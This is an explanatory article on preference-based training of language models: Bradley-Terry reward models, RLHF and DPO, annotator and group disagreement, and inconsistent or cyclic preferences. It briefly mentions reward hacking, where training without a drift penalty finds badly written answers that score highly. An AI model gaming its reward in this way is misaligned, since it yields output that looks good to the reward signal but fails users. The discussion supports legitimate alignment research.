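# Preference differences between user groups, inconsistent preferences, and the alignment of AI policies

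## How comparisons between answers become a trained policy

Developers train AI language models partly on judgments from people, called annotators, about which of two answers is better. Annotators disagree with one another, and a single annotator may choose one answer today and the other next week. Most developers still release one model for everybody, so training has to turn conflicting judgments into a single way of answering. Whose preferences the model follows depends on a few statistical ideas.

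A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. After that, they use comparisons between answers, because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct text to copy (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The approach goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which annotators compared short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

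Much of today's training needs no human judgment. In mathematics and coding, software can check the final result, and developers reward the model when the check succeeds. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) contrasts these tasks with subjective ones, such as creative work, where the reward has to come from human feedback, a learned model of preferences or another language model's labels. Liu and colleagues add that even a reliable checker usually captures a narrow kind of quality and misses helpfulness, safety, tone and style. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, describes using correctness rewards where a right answer exists and learned preference models for open-ended writing. Some of the labels used to train preference models now come from AI systems, though Liu and colleagues report that many developers keep some human supervision as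 an anchor. Google (2026), in a summary of Gemini's training data, still lists human-preference data for post-training, as did Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. The list doesn't give amounts, but it shows that a leading developer still uses such data.

### From a choice to a reward

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers from 21 language models. In the example, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that political positions change and a suggestion to check a recent source. The annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer.

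The training data from this episode include the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer, but not the reason for the choice. The annotator may have cared only about the name and found the warning tiresome, or may have liked the answer partly because of the warning. Developers collect such triples in bulk. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between 4 and 9 answers for each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons.

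The developers then fit a reward model to the triples. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer, the one that picks the next word, swapped for a layer that outputs a single number. The number is the answer's reward, and it stands for how good the answer is. No annotator ever supplies such a number, so the fit needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

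P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A is the Ramaphosa answer with a reward of 3 and B is the Zuma answer with a reward of 1, the difference is 2. σ(2) is 0.88, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A 88% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to Elo points in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

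Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each triple, the training software computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the reward model initially scores the Zuma answer 2 points higher than the Ramaphosa answer, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 12%, for a loss of 2.13. Once it scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13. Repeated over many thousands of triples, these adjustments produce a reward model that can also score answers no annotator has seen.

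Only the difference between rewards appears in the formula, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the prediction. If we add 100 to each, A has 103 and B has 101, but the difference is still 2 and the prediction is still 88%. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this to populations, where the added amount can vary by user type as well as by prompt.

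If one person's rewards for two answers are 3 and 1, and another's are 103 and 101, no set of comparisons could tell the two people apart or show that the second is happier with both answers. Developers choose the zero point by convention. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the answers their contractors had written scored 0 on average.

The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling both doubles the difference between them and moves the prediction from 88% to 98%. Within the model, the size of the difference measures how reliably a person picks A over B. Treating it as a measure of how much the person cares requires a further assumption.

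### From the reward to a policy

The trained model is a policy, in the sense of a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the two-stage procedure that fits a reward model to judgments and then trains the policy to score well on it. In the second stage the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for years the standard choice was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable in small steps. The target is:

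maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the policy being trained, and π₀ is the starting model, usually the one fine-tuned on written examples. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward-model score over prompts and π's answers to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average, over π's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability π gives the answer and the probability π₀ gives it. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized.

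Suppose the starting model gives A and B a 50% probability each, A has a reward of 2, B has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The table shows the target for three policies.

| Probability of answer A | Average reward | Drift from the start | Reward minus drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 88% | 1.76 | 0.33 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 |

A policy that always gives the better answer earns the most reward, but it scores lower overall than the 88% policy because it drifts further from the starting model. The 88% policy is the exact optimum here. The best policy takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results to sum to 1. Lowering β to 0.5 would raise A's share to 98%, and raising it to 4 would lower A's share to 62%. If the starting model had given A only 10%, the best policy at β = 1 would give A just 45%, despite A's higher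 reward. The policy's 88% therefore matches the annotators' 88% here because the starting model gave both answers equal probability and β = 1. A policy trained this way does not generally reproduce the split among its annotators.

The reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answers, and Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty for drift keeps the policy's answers close to those the model can score accurately. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply. Without it, training tends to find badly written answers that get high scores, a failure researchers call reward hacking. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive and overlong text as typical results.

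### Reaching the same target without a reward model

PPO is expensive, since the policy must keep generating fresh answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation or DPO, by running the reasoning backwards. If every reward function has a best policy, then a policy in training can be treated as the best policy for some reward function, and that reward function can be read off from it. Up to a constant, an answer's implied reward is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives:

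P(A beats B) = σ(β · log[π(A) / π₀(A)] − β · log[π(B) / π₀(B)])

The constant, which is the free constant from before, comes from the rescaling step. Computing it would require summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible, but it is the same for A and B, so it drops out of the difference. In the running example, a policy that has moved from 50% to 88% on A has an implied reward of 0.57 for A and −1.43 for B. The difference is 2, so the predicted chance of choosing A is 88%, as in the two-stage version.

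DPO then adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices probable, using the same kind of loss that fits a reward model. Each step raises the winning answer's probability relative to the losing one's, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the drift penalty still applies implicitly through π₀.

RLHF and DPO have the same objective in theory, but they can produce different policies when trained on real data. Liu and colleagues conclude that an explicit reward model can do better when data are scarce or the assumptions are wrong, while DPO suits policies flexible enough to capture the preferences directly. The choice matters less when people's preferences conflict, because both methods make the same simplification.

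### One reward for everyone

These formulas don't identify the annotator, so the same r has to account for every annotator's choices. This assumes that one reward function describes the whole population, which Shirali and colleagues call the preference homogeneity assumption. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) call the resulting practice "one-size-fits-all" in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. DPO makes the same assumption as RLHF, but its reward function is implicit in the policy.

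If everyone shares one reward function, disagreement can only be random error around it. If 100 annotators each judge the president pair once and 88 choose A, the best fit is a reward difference of about 2. Under this assumption, each annotator had an 88% chance of choosing A, and 12 happened to choose the other answer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* also assumed that annotators answer completely at random 10% of the time, on the grounds that people make some mistakes however obvious the choice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) similarly simulates annotators who mislabel a pair more often when the two answers have similar scores, with a quality setting that ranges from coin-flipping to perfect labels. Calling a label wrong assumes that one answer is correct, and here the correct answer is the one the shared reward function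 scores higher.

A common refinement gives each annotator a reliability number that multiplies the reward difference. At 0 the annotator chooses at random, and at high values the annotator nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward. This accounts for differences in care between annotators, but still assumes a single ranking of the answers. If the reliability number cannot be negative, a person who consistently and thoughtfully prefers the lower-ranked answer gets a low number, just as a careless annotator would.

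Some evidence supports this assumption. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on, so the contractors evidently shared many preferences. But they were all doing the same paid job under the same instructions, and OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers, so the result is weak evidence about a wider public. Even within this group, two contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. Most training comparisons had just one annotator, so the disagreements could not be located, and Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average contractor was always the right target. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes most disagreements in two other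 datasets to individual taste. If that is right, error is a poor explanation for many such disagreements.

The 88-to-12 split can reflect preference heterogeneity, inconsistency, or uncertainty from scarce data. Preference heterogeneity is a stable difference between people, as when 88 people would always choose A and the other 12 would always choose B. Inconsistency is when one person gives conflicting judgments on the same or equivalent material. Uncertainty from scarce data is the developer's uncertainty, which arises because a few judgments fit many possible reward functions and shrinks as the developer collects more judgments.

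One anonymous judgment per person cannot show whether a split comes from differences between people or from inconsistency within each person, but asking the same 100 people again could. If the split came only from stable differences between people, all 100 would repeat their first choice. If each person instead had an independent 88% chance of choosing A every time, only about 79 would.

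## How far people and groups disagree about AI answers

To measure disagreement, researchers need several people's judgments of the same answers, and most training data have only one. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously been released only with merged labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores gives the preference.

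A pair of answers counted as contested if annotators disagreed about which was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other. HelpSteer2's original release left out the examples with high disagreement, so a developer who trained on it would have seen less disagreement than there was among the annotators.

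### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
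|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |

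One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and annotators disagreed about which was better. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the model described itself as a server, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

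Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors like these, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error. The "errors" row covers mistakes in the answers, which some annotators missed or took less seriously than others, so it doesn't measure annotator error.

The conclusion is partly an inference, because the researchers saw that one of the two answers was much longer and attributed the split to length. Each annotator judged a pair only once, so some of these splits may come from annotators' inconsistency instead. Still, the data undermine the assumption that a dissenting label is wrong, because an answer to a question about necklaces has no correct length.

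The causes of disagreement also depend on what people ask. Safety and refusal style account for a good deal of the disagreement in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built to study harmful requests, so a figure such as 39% would change with a different mixture of prompts.

### Whether reward models notice a contested pair

A reward model could reflect a split between annotators by giving the two answers nearly equal rewards. To see whether this happens, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained some reward models on the majority's choice and others on every annotator's label for each dataset, then tested them on 500 pairs held out from training.

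On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict annotators' merged 1-to-5 scores scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when they agreed on a tie. When annotators sharply disagreed, the gap was 1.34 points, closer to that of a clear win than a tie. Such rewards push a policy towards one side of a dispute nearly as strongly as towards an answer that everybody prefers.

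In a further test, a small gap in predicted reward was no better than guessing at picking out the sharply contested pairs. The score is the chance that a contested pair gets a smaller gap than an uncontested one, so guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref when trained on majority labels and 0.44 when trained on all labels. Two large public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40. Training on all labels made the models less confident in general, but didn't help them identify the pairs people would disagree sharply about. On MultiPref pairs where people agreed, the models' average confidence in the answer they scored higher fell from 79% to 67%.

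Developers often evaluate a new system by asking a language model to pick the better of two answers. These AI judges also fail to distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. With one widely used judging prompt, the judge named a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of agreed ones. When annotators split over whether the model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer who chooses to have the model refuse whenever some users think it should will lose points for that policy.

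### How widely preferences vary when the answers differ

Annotators can only express a preference between the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, the comparisons will not show this difference, however varied the annotators are.

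The researchers tested how much people differ when they do get the choice. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, with four answers to each. One answer was a model's default reply. The researchers chose the other three so that two stood at opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced between them.

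The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One contrasts secular and rational values with traditional and religious ones, and the other contrasts self-expression with survival, meaning an emphasis on economic and physical security. Choices scored 1 at one end of a dimension, 0.5 if balanced and 0 at the other end, and a person's score was the average. In every country, scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

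Some of that spread is probably due to chance. These two dimensions covered 70% of the prompts, so each participant saw about 14 relevant prompts, or roughly seven per dimension if evenly divided. Someone who picked at random among the three selected answers on seven prompts would have a 25% chance of scoring at least 0.2 from the middle. Participants' choices varied considerably, but the spread overstates how much their stable preferences differed.

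The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41% of participants scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. When a model produced four answers to a prompt in the usual way, the set contained a traditional answer 15% of the time on average and a survival-oriented one 30%. Asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

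In PRISM, the dataset behind the South African president example, annotators talked to models, often about values, and chose among the replies. The first replies in each conversation came from a range of models, and later ones came from the model the annotator had preferred at the start. PRISM records who made each choice, which many datasets don't, but each prompt has only one annotator, so it can show that two people made different kinds of choices over their conversations, but not that they disagreed about the same pair of replies.

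Zhang, Milli and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate users who held a given value. For each PRISM prompt, it chose the answer that better fitted that value, and the researchers trained models on those choices. Models trained on choices between PRISM's original answers beat the untrained ones on that value little more often than chance. When the choices were between answers that one model had written to be diverse, the trained models won about 70–90% of the time. The simulated users were equally consistent in both cases, so the improvement came from the answers. Real annotators may disagree often when two answers are similar, because their choices are nearly random, but those disagreements contain little information about their values.

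The same team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset from annotators in the five countries. Annotators chose among four answers to each prompt in conversations of two to four turns. Some prompts were preset, and the annotators wrote others themselves. They explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The table compares Community Alignment with PRISM and HH, an earlier Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

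| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Records who made each choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Researchers can use the shared prompts to see how people in a population disagree about the same answers, and each person's longer record to see what that person tends to choose.

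### Gaps between men and women, liberals and conservatives, Black and White raters

These differences may not follow group lines. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for group differences among 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five prompts with one answer each, and rated every answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, stereotypical gender bias, and helpfulness on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings.

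The prompts were about gender, and many came from collections designed to provoke bad behaviour. A model without safety training wrote the answers, sometimes under instructions to reply as a believer in patriarchy, a Republican voter or an empathetic person. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, and they differed on 85% of them. The figure is high partly because even a single step from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a difference. Three people rating at random would differ 96% of the time.

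Individual raters also had mixed views of the same answer. Participants who rated an answer as emotionally aware also rated it as toxic 21% of the time and as stereotyped 34% of the time. A single comparison would reduce these mixed views to one choice.

To estimate the gaps, Ali and colleagues ran a regression on gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country together, adjusting for each participant's general tendency to rate high or low. They report that men rated the answers "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, which are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, and corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.82. If 50% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, their odds would be 1 and the men's odds would be 0.82, meaning that about 45% of men agreed. The table converts all the statistically significant gaps in this way.

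| Groups compared | Rating | Odds ratio | Share of first group agreeing, if 50% of second group agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitive and open | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black and White participants | Sensitive and open | 1.58 | 61% |
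| Black and White participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

Country made no significant difference on any of the five ratings. The seven gaps in the table come from 70 estimates, of which three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no groups differed. The gaps for gender bias, for age and for Black participants' ratings of sensitivity are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the two political gaps is weaker, and conservatives made up only 19% of the sample.

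### Training models on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. They used the same number of ratings from each group being compared. GPT-4o-mini rated the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1 and labeled each answer as emotionally aware or not. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time.

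Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity scores by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the share of emotionally aware answers by 4.9 percentage points, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 4.6 points. The choice of group affected only the quality being rated. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were as emotionally aware as those trained on men's.

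Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. A plausible explanation is leniency, since a group's ratings may change the model less if the group already finds most answers emotionally aware. But GPT-4o-mini assigned the final scores, and the experiment didn't have each group judge the model trained on its own ratings. A lower score therefore doesn't show that a model trained on Black participants' ratings would please Black users less. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes the model, but not whether each group got a model closer to its own preferences.

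The treatment of disagreement mattered more than the choice of raters. Ali and colleagues built five versions of the toxicity data from the same ratings and measured how far each reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models:

- Keeping every rating reduced it by 0.242.
- Averaging the ratings for each answer reduced it by 0.229.
- Taking the majority rating reduced it by 0.158.
- Using one rater's rating reduced it by 0.146.
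- Keeping only unanimous ratings reduced it by 0.039.

Keeping every rating was thus 53% more effective than majority voting, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that helps safety. But the versions differ in size. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 ratings, majority voting left one label for each of 1,761 answers, and requiring unanimity discarded about 85% of the answers. With around three raters per answer and five possible ratings, there was often no majority, and the procedure broke ties at random. This may be why majority voting did barely better than using one person's rating.

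The comparison with averaging is more informative. Averaging also leaves one label per answer and hides any disagreement, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using all the raters' judgments when setting a label, but much weaker evidence that a model has to preserve the disagreement itself. Lower toxicity is also a benefit only in the view of the raters who found the answers toxic.

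Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more. It fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point version and 0.198 with a binary version, so the five-point reduction was 22% larger than the binary one. Both coarser versions were converted from the same five-point ratings, and the binary conversion dropped every "neutral". The binary version may therefore have done worse partly because it had fewer ratings, and people might answer a real yes-or-no question differently.

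A last experiment trained models for both low toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. Group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method whose "groups" are batches of sampled answers rather than people, reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by only 0.029. Training with DPO for low toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, so adding the second goal made the reduction about a third smaller.

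### What a group tells us about a person

Before training, Ali and colleagues measured how well members of each group agreed with one another about toxicity. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. If gender or politics accounted for most of the disagreement, people who shared them would agree far more than this. Similarly, choices varied widely within every country in the five-country survey.

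The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's views from a group average. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, X and Y, choose between a short answer and a long one. The short answer is preferred by 60 people in group X and 45 in group Y. That 15-point gap is larger than any in the US and German study, and a newspaper could fairly report that X prefers short answers and Y prefers long ones.

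If we don't know a person's group, the best guess at what they chose is always "short", which is right for 105 of the 200 people, or 52.5%. If we know the group, we guess "short" for X and "long" for Y, and we are right for 60 + 55 = 115 people, or 57.5%, an improvement of five percentage points. Two people picked from different groups would disagree 51% of the time, and two from the same group about 49% of the time.

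With the smaller gaps that Ali and colleagues found, knowing the group may not help predict a person's judgment at all. If 50% of women and 45% of men call an answer toxic, the best guess for a man is "not toxic", and either guess is equally good for a woman. Guessing "not toxic" for everybody is right 52.5% of the time, and knowing the person's gender doesn't improve on that. Combining several attributes could do somewhat better, but the low agreement within groups suggests that much would remain unexplained. A person's own earlier choices are more direct information, and the long individual records in Community Alignment make it possible to use them.

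Group averages still matter to a developer who pools judgments. In the example, if annotators are drawn equally from X and Y, 52.5% prefer the short answer. If 80% of the annotators come from Y, only 48% prefer it, so the majority favors the long answer. Methods that train on group labels can correct for this imbalance even if the labels provide little information about any one user. Without the labels, the developer would see only that most annotators preferred the long answer.

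## When one person's answers are inconsistent

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 60 of them choose A. Those 60 may firmly prefer A while the other 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 may lean slightly towards A and each pick it 60% of the time. The pooled data look the same in both cases, so a reward model fitted to them will score A about 0.4 points higher than B either way.

As with the earlier 88–12 split, asking everyone again shows whether their preferences are firm or inconsistent. People with firm preferences always repeat their first choice, while people who each pick A 60% of the time repeat theirs only 52% of the time (36% choose A twice and 16% choose B twice).

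The two cases also need different remedies. If people's preferences are firm, collecting more judgments won't help, because any single answer disappoints at least 40 people. The developer can satisfy everyone only by giving different people different answers. If everybody has the same weak preference for A, one policy can serve them all, and more judgments make the estimate of that preference more precise. A personalised model trained on one choice per person would then give 40 people the wrong answer, because they happened not to choose A that time.

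### Asking people twice

Few datasets contain repeated comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, had ten participants compare the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 preferences they had first called strong (74%), but only 17 of the 29 they had called slight (59%). The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on strong preferences.

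We would expect a repeat rate of 68% if each person picked their own favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A model that always predicted each person's favourite would then be right about only 80% of their choices. This is a rough estimate from ten people, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat.

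Some judgments are more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating fell within one point of the original. Random ratings would be that close only about half the time. But judging how similar two answers are is a different task from choosing the better one.

Pooled preferences can be stable even when individual preferences are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and found nearly the same preferences in each half, with a reliability of about 0.97. With enough people, the 60–40 split would also reappear in each half, whether or not each person answered consistently.

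### Why a person's answers change

Pollsters and psychologists have studied unstable answers for decades. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses that work to sort annotators' responses into types.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but responds because the task requires it. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated.

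A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described an example called a preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher number when they evaluate each separately. Some AI datasets record choices and others record scores, so the same annotators could train a model to favor A or B depending on which the developer asks for.

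A measurement artifact is a response that reflects a problem with the task, such as an annotator misreading the answer or misunderstanding the scale.

People may also read a criterion differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so asking the same person twice won't reveal the difference. Researchers would have to interview annotators or compare how groups respond across many items. Rewording the guidelines can also lower agreement between annotators, even when they consider the tasks equivalent. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.72 after such a change.

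| Source of conflicting judgments | Would people repeat their answers? | Remedy suggested by Ghafouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | About as often as chance | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Less often if the wording or setting changes | Improve the question and interpret answers cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | Not reliably | Fix the task or screen annotators |
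| Different readings of a criterion | Yes | Define the criterion more clearly |
| Genuine difference between people | Yes | Use methods that represent the difference |

Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are hard to tell apart by behaviour alone. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on that preference can be reasonable.

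### Preferences that form a cycle

An annotator can also be inconsistent across three answers, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 paper is a standard reference on such intransitive preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says these cycles occur when different features decide different comparisons. Suppose A is slightly more accurate and slightly longer than B, and B is slightly more accurate and slightly longer than C. Someone who prefers shorter answers but ignores small differences in length will choose A over B and B over C. But the differences in length add up, so the same person may choose C over A because C is noticeably shorter.

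No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. If people make each of these three choices 70% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that reward models have the same limitation if they combine several scores into one number.

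Pooled data can contain a cycle even when every person is consistent. Suppose one person ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how developers prepared data for a family of reward models, lists near ties, subjective tasks and conflicts between groups as common sources of cycles. The developers corrected or gave less weight to comparisons that contradicted a trusted reward model. That is reasonable for near ties, but when groups disagree it can erase one group's preferences.

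### Conflicting scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In the first, PRISM, annotators both scored answers and chose between them. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was. The scale ran from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example for 0 and a question about trafficking children as the example for 100. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write versions of many requests at different levels of harm, then selected mostly borderline ones.

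Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to test whether people repeat their ratings, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same annotator. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers and measured the similarity between lists, with 1 as a perfect match. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, which has no identical prompts. A pair counted as inconsistent if its two ratings differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

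Many of these gaps need not be inconsistencies. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 pairs had both a matching prompt and the same answer. In the others, the annotator scored two different answers and may have liked one more. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, close to the 55% from a robustness check that used the same threshold on 43,933 pairs. Many of those pairs probably compare different answers too, because PRISM's annotators scored several models' answers to the same opening prompt.

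The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In the other four, they expected people to rate one request as more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic animal abuse. About 106 of the 240 gaps came from annotators who gave the higher harm rating to the request expected to be more harmful.

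On the three reworded pairs, the annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On the other four pairs, annotators rated the less harmful request more than 15 points above the worse one in 8% of cases. The gaps of more than 30 points and these reversals make up 78 of the 673 cases, or 12%, which is a fairer estimate of inconsistency than 36%. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The average rating for the reactor requests fell from 80 to 65 between the two wordings, so many annotators may have seen a real difference.

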